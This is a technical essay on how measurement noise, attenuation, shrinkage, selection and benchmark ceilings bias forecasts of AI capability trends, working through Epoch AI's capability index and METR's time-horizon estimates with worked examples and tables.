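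The correlation between one gain on a task and the next was close to zero on two large collections of tasks, BIG-bench and MMLU. For PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4 percent of the variance in gains from 62 to 540 billion. Converting Gopher's percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, did not make its gains more predictable. Vance concluded that recent improvement on a task had "exactly zero predictive power" for the next improvement.

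One reader replied that pure noise would not give a correlation of zero. If the middle model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. When the noise in each score is independent,

covariance of observed gains = covariance of true gains − variance of the noise in the middle score.

If all three models were equally good and differed only by chance, the correlation would be −0.5. A correlation near zero therefore suggests some real momentum, roughly enough to offset the noise. Vance's simulation of 60 tasks also gave negative correlations when noise was high, but Vance doubted that momentum and noise would cancel so neatly every time.

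The smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation. They scored close to 25 percent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers, so much of the difference between them was noise. Chance alone gives such a model's score a standard deviation of more than 4 percentage points on a 100-question task and about 1 point on the largest MMLU task, which has 1,534 questions.

Another reply offered an explanation that does not require exact cancellation. Each task may follow its own S-shaped curve, with the steep part starting at a model size that is hard to predict. The step from 7 to 280 billion parameters is a factor of 40, so most of the improvement on a task could happen in that one step, and the gain in the previous step would be of little use in predicting it. A different critic objected that comparing a single pair of models gives only one observation, however many tasks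 are included.

These models are now long out of date, but individual tasks remain difficult to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the record of such laws as mixed, and notes that many researchers now predict task performance from a model's loss instead of its compute. This method works well when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change.

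Better methods can make task accuracy somewhat more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy on a task from the model's earlier results on that task and detailed information about its losses. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, 44 percent lower than that of a standard S-shaped scaling law. According to the paper, averages over many tasks also follow smooth curves, even though single tasks may level off or get worse. This is partly because independent errors cancel. The sampling noise in an average of 60 similar tasks is about one eighth of the noise in a single task.

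### Where the argument fails

The argument that forecasts are unbiased depends on the errors averaging zero at the future date as well as in the data, which they will not do if the curve has the wrong shape. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found a related problem in mathematics, where the boundary of scores at a given level of compute kept rising over time, an improvement that a curve based on compute alone would have missed. Noisy inputs also bias forecasts by flattening the curve, an effect called attenuation. This matters when the input is an outsider's estimate of training compute, but very little when it is a release date, which contains almost no error.

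Choosing data by outcome can also bias the line. If the forecaster in the example discarded every score below 20, only extremely lucky models would remain from the first year. The line would start too high and rise too slowly, and its forecast for year 6 would be too low.

Even the best possible forecast will look too low to people who judge it only by the highest outcomes. Suppose 100 skills all follow the trend in the example, with independent scatter, and the forecast for each in year 6 is 60. The five highest outcomes will average about 70. Someone who has to prepare for whichever skill advances furthest should forecast that maximum, which is about 72 or 73, and leave the forecast for each individual skill at 60.

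## Do errors in the inputs flatten an extrapolated trend?

Random errors in the inputs flatten the trend. They spread the data points horizontally without changing their heights, so the best-fitting line is shallower than the true one, and extending it gives forecasts that are too low at the high end. This effect, called attenuation or regression dilution, biases the slope of the line. Unlike outcome-conditional shrinkage, it can distort a forecast even when nobody has selected cases by their outcomes.

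Suppose the true relationship has slope β, and a forecaster records each input with an error that averages zero and is unrelated to both the true input and the outcome. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the recorded input and the outcome, divided by the variance of the recorded input. The error doesn't vary with the outcome, so the covariance stays at β × σ_range², where σ_range is the standard deviation of the true inputs. But the error does add to the variance, which becomes σ_range² + σ_error². Dividing one by the other gives

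average fitted slope = β × 1 / (1 + (σ_error/σ_range)²).

This fraction, called the attenuation factor, does not depend on the number of data points, so collecting more data does not correct the slope. It does not depend on noise in the outcome either, because that noise moves points up as often as down at every input. The amount of data and the noise in the outcome affect only the precision of the slope. If the true slope is 10 and the attenuation factor is 0.74, 20 data points might give a slope of 7.4 with a standard error of 2.2, which leaves 10 within the plausible range. With 2,000 points the standard error would be 0.2, and the forecaster would wrongly rule out 10.

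*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) applies the formula to astronomy, where researchers estimate the properties of stars from their spectra. The brightness at a given wavelength typically differs between stars by at most about 10 percent of its normal level. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the error is 1 percent, so the range is ten times the error and the slope is multiplied by 0.99. At a ratio of 30, the range is three times the error and the slope is multiplied by 0.9. At a ratio of 10, the range equals the error and the slope is halved.

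Ting checked these factors on 10,000 simulated cases. The inputs were evenly spread, so a shortage of extreme examples could not have caused the flattening. Because the outcomes contained no noise, R² equals the attenuation factor, and a plot of predictions against outcomes looks like outcome-conditional shrinkage. Adding noise to the outcomes separates the two effects, since it lowers R² without changing the attenuation factor.

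Input errors also flatten the trends that more flexible models fit. In Ting (2026), *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, a neural network with more than 4,000 parameters showed the same attenuation as a straight line. Attenuation can be greater for curved relationships. When the input's range is ten times its error, Ting's approximation puts the attenuation at 1 percent for a straight line, 4 percent for a squared term and 8 percent for a cubed one.

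### How large are the errors in training compute?

AI developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of that speed achieved in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model. It takes OpenAI's reported figure of about 2,500 chip-days and assumes 30 percent utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 percent, so the choice of utilization alone could change the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

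Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes of certainty, with 90 percent ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, their standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A model's class depends on whichever of its compute, size and training data is least certain, so the error in compute alone may be smaller. GPT-4 is in the least certain class because its estimate depends on second-hand reports.

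The amount of flattening also depends on how widely the models in the sample differ in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 therefore span about four orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1.6 orders of magnitude. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. A sample of only recent frontier models could easily have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude or less.

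The table shows how these errors would affect a forecast for compute two orders of magnitude above the sample average. In this illustrative example, a capability index truly rises by 10 points for each order of magnitude of compute, so the correct forecast is a gain of 20 points.

| Error in compute (orders of magnitude) | Slope kept, spread of 1.5 | Forecast gain | Slope kept, spread of 0.5 | Forecast gain |
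|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 19.2 | 74% | 14.7 |
| 0.6 | 86% | 17.2 | 41% | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 14.7 | 24% | 4.7 |

With an error of 0.3, the forecast from the wide sample is less than one point too low, while the one from frontier models underestimates the gain by more than a quarter. The shortfall grows as the forecast moves further from the average of the data. Restricting a sample to recent frontier models makes attenuation much worse, even though those models are the most similar to future ones.

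Suppose a dangerous capability lies 20 points above the sample average. On the true line, that score takes 100 times the average compute. With an error of 0.3, the compute requirement estimated from the wide sample is 1.2 times the true one, and the estimate from the frontier sample is more than five times too high. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the forecast from the wide sample would be about six weeks too late, and the forecast from the frontier sample about a year too late.

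### Errors that do not flatten the line

The formula assumes classical error, in which the recorded value is the truth plus an unrelated error. Sometimes the truth is instead the recorded value plus an unrelated error. This is Berkson error, named after Joseph Berkson, who also took part in the calibration debate. It does not flatten a straight line. If

true input = recorded input + error,

then the outcome is β × recorded input, plus β × error, plus the usual scatter. The error is unrelated to the recorded input, so it only adds to the scatter, and the slope is right on average.

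A laboratory running its own scaling experiments is in this position. It chooses a compute budget for each run, though crashes and restarts may change the actual amount slightly. It can also count the operations afterwards, which removes most of the remaining error. Its own scaling law should therefore be almost free of attenuation, which is mainly a problem for outsiders.

Outsiders' estimates can contain both kinds of error. Suppose a developer reports its chip-days accurately, and an analyst assumes 40 percent utilization for every model. The true compute equals the estimate multiplied by the ratio of actual to assumed utilization. If utilization is unrelated to the size of the run, this is Berkson error and doesn't flatten the slope. A mistaken leak about the number of chips is closer to classical error. The percentages in the table are calculated as if all the error were classical, so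 the real flattening could be considerably smaller.

Errors in release dates flatten the trend even less. Most release dates are public. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month if only the day is missing, and 1 July if the month is missing too. Even if every date in a four-year sample were off by a random error with a standard deviation of nine days, the slope would shrink by less than 0.1 percent. Entering the middle of a period is also closer to Berkson error, because the true date is equally likely to fall on either side.

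### When every estimate is too high

Overestimating every model's input by the same factor does not flatten the line either. On a log scale, this adds a constant to each input, which shifts the line to the right without changing its slope.

This may have happened to some extent with Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates of their compute were typically too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point and added that some models used far less.

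Suppose outsiders overestimated every model's compute by a factor of three, or about 0.48 orders of magnitude. In the example, their forecast for a planned run of known size would be 4.8 points too low, whatever the size. Their forecast would be right for a model whose compute they had overestimated by the same factor, because the two errors would cancel. Similarly, a constant delay between training and release shifts a trend line plotted by date without changing how fast capability appears to grow.

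Kaplan's statement covers only Claude models, though, and an overestimate limited to one developer is not constant across a sample that includes others. If the estimates were triple the true values for half the models in a frontier sample and accurate for the rest, the difference would act like random error. With a true spread of 0.5 in both halves and no other error, the slope would shrink to about 81 percent of its true size.

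The overestimates may vary even among Claude models. Vladimir Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 models but, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶. Nesov notes that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. If outsiders overestimated the middle-sized models and were right about the largest, their estimates would understate the gap between the two groups and make the fitted slope too steep. If the overestimates instead grew with model size, the slope would be too flat. Knowing that the estimates were too high on average is not enough to tell which happened.

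A different problem arises when compute is estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI sometimes does this when little else is known about a model, using a curve fitted to other models. It advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute. If a model scored well because of a better training method, its compute estimate would be too high, which would place the model on the fitted curve and hide the improvement.

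### When is the flattened line still the right one?

The flattened line can still be the best predictor for a new model from the same population whose compute is estimated in the same way. If a model's compute estimate is unusually high, it is probably an overestimate. In the frontier example, the error is 0.3 and the spread is 0.5. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, models whose estimates are one order of magnitude above average have true compute that is, on average, only 0.74 orders above average. Their average gain is therefore 7.4 points, as the flattened line predicts.

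Using the true slope with these noisy estimates would make the forecasts worse. Leaving aside the ordinary scatter in scores, the typical error would be 3.0 points, compared with 2.6 for the flattened line.

A forecast for a planned run of known size should use the true slope. If a laboratory has decided to use 100 times the sample's average compute, the compute figure contains no overestimate to discount, and the forecast should be a gain of 20 points instead of 14.7. Ting derives the same shortfall for cases with a given true input. The average prediction for these cases lies only a fraction of the true distance from the mean, equal to the ratio of the attenuated slope to the true slope.

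The flattened line also fails for a new generation of models, even if outsiders estimate their compute as imprecisely as before. Suppose the new generation averages 100 times the compute of the old sample. If the errors average zero, the estimates will also average 100 times as much, so the line will predict a gain of 14.7 points for models that actually gain 20. The flatter slope was right for the old sample because most models with very high estimates had true compute nearer the old average, but in the new generation high compute is normal. Extrapolation therefore generally needs the true slope, even when the inputs are noisy.

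### Correcting the slope

If the forecaster knows the attenuation factor, the simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by it. This factor, also called the reliability of the input, is the share of the recorded variance that comes from real differences. One way to measure it is to have two teams independently estimate the same models' compute. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of estimates equals the reliability. If both teams rely on the same leaked figure, their estimates will agree too closely and the correction will be too small.

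The reliability used to correct a slope also has to come from a comparable sample. Correcting a slope fitted to frontier models might require a reliability of 0.74. Using a value of 0.96, estimated from models spanning many orders of magnitude, would barely change the slope.

Misjudging the size of the input error matters most when the sample is narrow. Suppose the recorded compute of frontier models has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the forecaster assumes an error of 0.3. If the error is really 0.2, the corrected slope will be 20 percent too steep. If it is 0.4, the slope will still be 28 percent too flat. In the wide sample, the same mistakes would change the slope by only about 2 or 3 percent. Dividing by the reliability also magnifies the random error in the slope.

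Averaging three independent estimates of each model's compute would avoid some of this guesswork. It would reduce an error of 0.3 to about 0.17, and the frontier slope would then keep 89 percent of its size instead of 74 percent.

Another method, total least squares, minimizes the perpendicular rather than vertical distances from the points to the line. Deming regression is a more general version that weights the horizontal and vertical errors by their sizes. As Ting explains, it estimates each case's true input by combining the recorded value with the value implied by its outcome. The noisier the recorded input, the more weight the outcome receives.

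Deming regression requires the ratio of the two error variances, and the vertical variance must include all the scatter around the line, not just measurement error. Models with equal compute can also differ because one has better data or algorithms. Suppose the frontier models in the example scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the error in measuring their scores is only 1 point. Using the full 5 points recovers the true slope of 10. Using only 1 point gives a slope of about 19, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 7.4, because score gains from better algorithms are then attributed to unrecorded compute. Plain total least squares also assumes equal errors in whatever units the chart uses, so rescaling the capability index can change the answer.

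A forecaster who doesn't know the error sizes can still set limits on the true slope. If the errors are classical and unrelated to the scatter in outcomes, it lies between the slopes of the usual regression line and the reverse regression line. In the example these are 7.4 and 20, a range too wide to be much use in planning.

Ting's method LatentNN extends Deming regression to neural networks. During training it adjusts both the network f and an estimate x̂ of every true input, so as to minimize

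Σ (y − f(x̂))² / σ_y² + Σ (x − x̂)² / σ_x²

where x and y are the recorded input and outcome, and σ_x and σ_y are the sizes of their errors. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the estimated inputs close to the recorded ones.

In tests with one input, LatentNN removed the attenuation on average, even when the error was as large as the input's range and an ordinary network kept only half of the slope. Its results varied more from run to run when the error was that large. With three correlated inputs and equally large errors, LatentNN raised the slope between predictions and true outcomes from about 0.2 to 0.7. With ten or more correlated inputs, the slope reached about 0.9 for errors that large and almost 1 for errors of at most half the range.

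Ting trained the networks on 1,000 examples with known error sizes. Outsiders have far fewer frontier models to study and only rough ranges for the errors in compute estimates, so this kind of correction would be much less dependable for AI trends. The same difficulty affects other noisy inputs, such as a capability index used to predict another benchmark, or the human task times behind METR's time horizons. SIMEX, which adds noise to the inputs and extrapolates back to zero error, also requires an estimate of the original error.

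## Are the measured scores of the strongest models too low or too high?

Errors that depend on a model's capability change the slope of a trend line, because the strongest models are usually also the newest. If the strongest models' scores are too low, the trend looks too shallow and forecasts come out too low. Random errors do not flatten the trend, as long as they average zero at every level of capability.

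Most of the evidence suggests that the two best-known summary measures don't underestimate the strongest models. The Epoch Capabilities Index hardly pulls these models' scores toward the average, and METR's time horizons for them have probably been too high. But faulty questions and a shortage of hard ones can still make a top model look less capable than it is.

### Kelley's formula

A student's test score is not the best estimate of the student's ability, because the highest scorers have usually had some good luck. In the 1920s the American psychologist Truman Kelley proposed a correction:

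estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

Reliability is again the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences. Suppose a group of AI models averages 140 on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 10 in true capability and 2 in measurement error. The reliability is 100/104, or 0.96, so a model that scores 166 has an estimated true score of 165. If the same model is instead grouped with recent frontier models that average 160, with a true standard deviation of 3 and the same measurement error, the reliability is only 0.69 and the estimate is 164.2.

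These corrected scores are better for judging a single model but worse for fitting a trend. Pulling every score toward one average for all years lowers the new models' scores and raises the old ones', which multiplies the slope by the reliability. The trend would be 4 percent too shallow with a reliability of 0.96 and 20 percent too shallow with 0.8. The uncorrected scores give the right slope on average. Forecasters can still correct individual scores without flattening the trend if they pull each one toward the trend's value at that model's release date.

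Item response models, the statistical models behind many school tests, can shrink scores in the same way. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* describes three ways to score a test-taker. Maximum likelihood gives the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. The other two methods combine the answers with a prior, which is an assumption about how ability varies in the population, and give either the peak or the average of the resulting distribution. If the prior and the measurement error are both normal, that average equals Kelley's estimate.

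The pull toward the average is strongest for people who find the test easy. An examiner learns most about a person's ability from a question that person has an even chance of answering correctly, and about one thirteenth as much from a question they have a 98 percent chance of answering correctly. Consider a test of 20 equally difficult questions, in a population where each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. The reliability is about 0.83 for a person expected to get half the questions right, but only 0.28 for one expected to get 98 percent right. A perfect paper has no finite maximum-likelihood score, because a higher assumed ability always makes a perfect paper more probable. Adding a prior gives a finite score, but that score depends heavily on the prior.

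### How much does the Epoch index shrink top scores?

Ho and colleagues included a penalty on large values when they fitted the model behind the index. Their robustness checks did not vary its strength, but its effect can be worked out from the formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The procedure minimizes

Σ(predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (Σc² + Σd² + Σs²)

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. As before, c is a model's capability, d a benchmark's difficulty and s its steepness. With the 179 models and 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, the fraction in front of the penalty is about 0.0004. If the benchmark values stay fixed, the penalty changes a model's capability by roughly

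−0.0004 × c / Σ[s × p(1 − p)]²

where p is the model's expected score on each of its benchmarks.

On the original scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and one unit equaled about 24 points on today's index. Suppose a model that strong has results on only four benchmarks, all as steep as WeirdML. The penalty lowers its index by about 0.03 points if it scores 50 percent on each benchmark, and by about 0.8 points if it scores 95 percent on each. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so even the larger reduction equals only about three weeks of progress.

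Epoch AI reverses some of that loss when it rescales the results to fit its two reference models. If the penalty shrank every capability by the same percentage, rescaling would undo it completely, so only uneven shrinkage affects the published scores.

Epoch AI has since replaced this method with a Bayesian model for the general index. Its *Alexander Barry* page lists a report on the change dated 4 November 2026. Epoch AI gave the new model a flat prior, which treats every capability from −50 to 50 on the internal scale as equally likely in advance. Judging by the steepness of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, those limits are hundreds of index points from any current model. Within them, the prior does not pull a strong model's score toward the average.

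If anything, the new method could make top scores slightly too high. A model that does well on nearly every benchmark could be much better than its results show, so its range of plausible capabilities has a long upper tail. Epoch AI reports the average of that range, which the tail pulls upward. The effect is limited because a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included in the index. The separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity still use the old penalty.

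### METR's slope penalty

METR also used a penalty until March 2026, and it had the opposite effect from Kelley's formula. In a note that month, METR described its suite as about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits its S-shaped success curve to each model's results. It chooses the 50 percent horizon h and the slope β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving each task in a large family less weight. The 80 percent horizon follows from the same two numbers:

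80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a β of 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then, the 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

The mistake was an extra term that rewarded small values of β. Instead of maximizing the likelihood alone, METR's procedure maximized

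10 × log-likelihood − β²

and so made every curve too shallow. The penalty did not apply to h, so each curve could still match the model's overall success rate. It therefore pivoted around the middle of the task range. If m is a typical task length and q the model's success rate at that length, then

log h = log m + log[q / (1 − q)] / β.

The last term is positive for a strong model and negative for a weak one, and a smaller β moves it further from zero. The table shows the effect when a typical task takes one hour.

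| Success rate on one-hour tasks | Horizon if β is 0.60 | Horizon if β is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.1 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20% | 6.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

So the penalty shrank the slopes but spread out the horizons, which made progress look faster than it was. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier ones changed less. A 20 percent fall is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated for models since 2023.

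The penalty generally lowered 80 percent horizons for all models, because a shallower curve tends to drop below 80 percent at a shorter task length.

### Failures on easy tasks

Removing the penalty did not solve the whole problem, because the curve can still be too shallow. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a failure where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50 percent. The fitting procedure limits that drop by flattening the curve, which again raises a strong model's 50 percent horizon.

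METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50 percent horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of the task suite.

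METR then tried about a dozen ways to fit the data, including capping predicted success at 99.5 percent and using curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Sharing one slope is also a form of shrinkage, but it pulls the slopes toward their average instead of toward zero. With this method, the estimated 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.

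### Overestimated task lengths

The horizons also depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a human. Where possible, METR pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A researcher estimates the length of the other tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the suite released in January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

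METR measured the noise in these task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with human times where it had both. About 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80 percent of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

With so much noise, many of the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated. Applying Kelley's formula to the logarithms of the task lengths gives the likely size of the error. Suppose the typical task takes half an hour, and the natural logarithms of the true lengths have a standard deviation of 2. If a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, its most likely true length is about 7.6 hours. If the 16 hours came from timing one person instead, the most likely true length would be about 10 hours, and if it came from timing three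 people, about 13.5 hours.

A model that succeeds at half of the tasks recorded as taking 16 hours will seem to have a 16-hour horizon, even if most of them take less time. Noise in the task lengths also flattens the success curve, as errors in any input do. A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50 percent horizon but lowers 80 percent horizons. The 80 percent horizons fall because, when a long task is wrongly recorded as short, a model's failure at it looks like unreliability on short tasks.

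As a simple check, METR capped the recorded length of every task at eight hours. The 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15 percent, with less effect on older models and on 80 percent horizons. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so their results did not depend only on tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated. The test is crude because the cap would lower horizons even if the original lengths were right, and it does not correct errors below the cap, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

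### Estimating the effect of the noise

METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded task lengths, but METR could add more and see how the horizons changed. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the existing noise. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of one person's time, less when several people had completed the task, and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate.
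2. Add extra noise with a variance λ times the existing variance, creating 200 altered datasets for each value of λ. METR left the shortest tasks unchanged, because it had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
3. Fit the horizon model to every altered dataset, then fit the relationship

 horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ).

4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing all the original noise. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−b).

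For Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon fell by 36 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The same formula implies that doubling the variance of the noise would raise the observed horizon by about 57 percent. METR repeated the calculation with other success curves.

| Success curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7h 38m | −36% | 1h 16m | +9% |
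| Success capped at 99.5% | 7h 4m | −37% | 1h 25m | +11% |
| Same slope for all models | 7h 51m | −6% | 1h 30m | −6% |
| Weibull survival curve | 6h 49m | −39% | 1h 14m | +9% |

The corrected 50 percent horizons are within about an hour of one another, although the common-slope curve's horizon was much lower than the others before correction. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all four results depend on the same estimate of the noise.

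METR warns against relying on the exact figures, because SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level that nobody has observed. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150 percent. Overall, METR guesses that correcting for task-length noise would lower frontier models' 50 percent horizons, as measured with the logistic curve, by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. The same correction might raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, with a plausible range from zero to 50 percent.

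The noise had little effect on the 50 percent horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have made recent progress look faster than it was. A reduction of 36 percent is about 0.65 doublings, or 12 weeks of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was between seven and eight doublings above METR's January estimate of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4. Removing 0.65 of those doublings would lower the average growth rate between the two models by about 8 percent.

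Other choices also affect the horizons. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, METR explained that it ignores failed human attempts because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failure after six hours as evidence that a task takes longer than six hours would increase the recorded task lengths, and therefore the horizons. Using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the recorded lengths by about 25 percent. Timing the fastest engineers would lower them, since those engineers would need less time than the people METR hired.

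If one of these choices changes every task length by the same factor, it moves the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. But people probably fail long tasks more often than short ones, so ignoring failures could understate the lengths of long tasks the most and partly offset the exaggeration from noise.

### The luck of the top scorer

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, even if every individual score is right on average. Suppose several models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The top score exceeds the true capability by an average of 1.16σ with five models and 1.54σ with ten. Kelley's formula removes this bias because the reliability is zero when models don't differ in capability, so every estimate equals the group average.

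Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for two record-setting models imply a σ of roughly 1 to 1.4 points. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a range from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3. With a σ of 1.2, the highest-scoring of five equally capable models would score 1.4 points too high, which is about five weeks of progress. The highest-scoring of ten would score 1.8 points too high.

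The inflation is much smaller if one model is clearly ahead, whether because of a breakthrough or a lasting difference between developers. If the best model leads its only rival by 3σ, the expected excess is less than 0.01σ. Close races are more common. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. If each score had an independent standard error of 1.2 points, a two-point lead would be 1.2 times the standard error of the difference between two scores.

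Selection has less effect on the trend than on the latest record. If every record is 1.4 points too high, the trend line is also 1.4 points too high, but its slope is right. The slope is too steep only if the inflation grows, for example because more developers compete at the frontier. Going from five equally capable models to ten would add less than half a point to the inflation, spread over the years the change took.

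The potential error is larger for METR's horizons. METR's 95 percent ranges have historically extended by about a factor of two in each direction, so σ is about half a doubling. If this error were entirely independent between models, the highest-scoring of five equally capable models would have a measured horizon about 50 percent too long. But the models all attempt the same tasks, so they share much of the error. An unusually easy set of long tasks raises every strong model's measured horizon without helping one beat another.

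Developers may also publish only their most flattering benchmark scores, a problem Epoch AI acknowledges and tries to limit by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with those on benchmarks they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier. But splitting the benchmarks at random often produced gaps of that size, so the result was not statistically significant.

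Ho and colleagues also selected slightly for high scores by keeping only a model's highest result when it had been tested in several settings. If two settings differ only by chance, this adds an average of 0.56σ to the model's score on that benchmark.

### When the hard tasks run out

Tests can also underestimate the strongest models, because a score cannot exceed 100 percent. On ARC-AGI, the expected score rises by 47 percentage points as the index goes from 140 to 150, but by only 3 points, from 96 to 99 percent, as it goes from 160 to 170.

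Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. If 5 percent of the answers in ARC-AGI's answer key were wrong, a perfect model would score 95 percent, and that score by itself would imply an index of only about 159. The other benchmarks in the index would correct some of the error if they still had questions the model could not answer.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes a trade-off in benchmark design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark can detect small differences in ability near that level but measures little elsewhere. Spreading the questions over many levels of difficulty widens the range of ability it can measure, but leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

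METR's horizons have no fixed maximum, so a shortage of hard tasks mainly makes them unstable. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, its success curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest tasks, and the crossing point depends heavily on the curve's slope, β. For a model that succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the horizon from 10.1 hours to 7.2. For one that succeeds at 95 percent, the same change cuts it from 135 hours to 67.

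METR's January 2026 update shows how much extra tasks can reduce uncertainty. It raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of the 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Central estimates also changed, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55 percent and those of two GPT-4 versions falling by 35 and 57 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of this to a slightly different mix of task difficulties.

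Even after the update, a few tasks could have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. When METR excluded all tasks with public solutions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimization problems, which make up much of RE-Bench.

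The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results and finds that difficulty varies widely among tasks that take people about the same time. A small set of long tasks may therefore be unusually easy or hard for AI, even if METR has timed them perfectly.

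On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours is best treated as a lower bound. If the true horizon were 32 hours, a forecaster who entered 16 would place the model one doubling too low, or more than four months of progress. Leaving the model out would also bias the trend downward, because it would discard a result for being high. A better method is censored regression, which records only that the horizon is above 16 hours and uses the rest of the data to estimate how far above.

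The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should raise this limit. But timing volunteers or contractors on them is expensive, so errors in the tasks' estimated lengths could become a larger part of the uncertainty.

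## How much does the choice of curve change the forecast at the high end?

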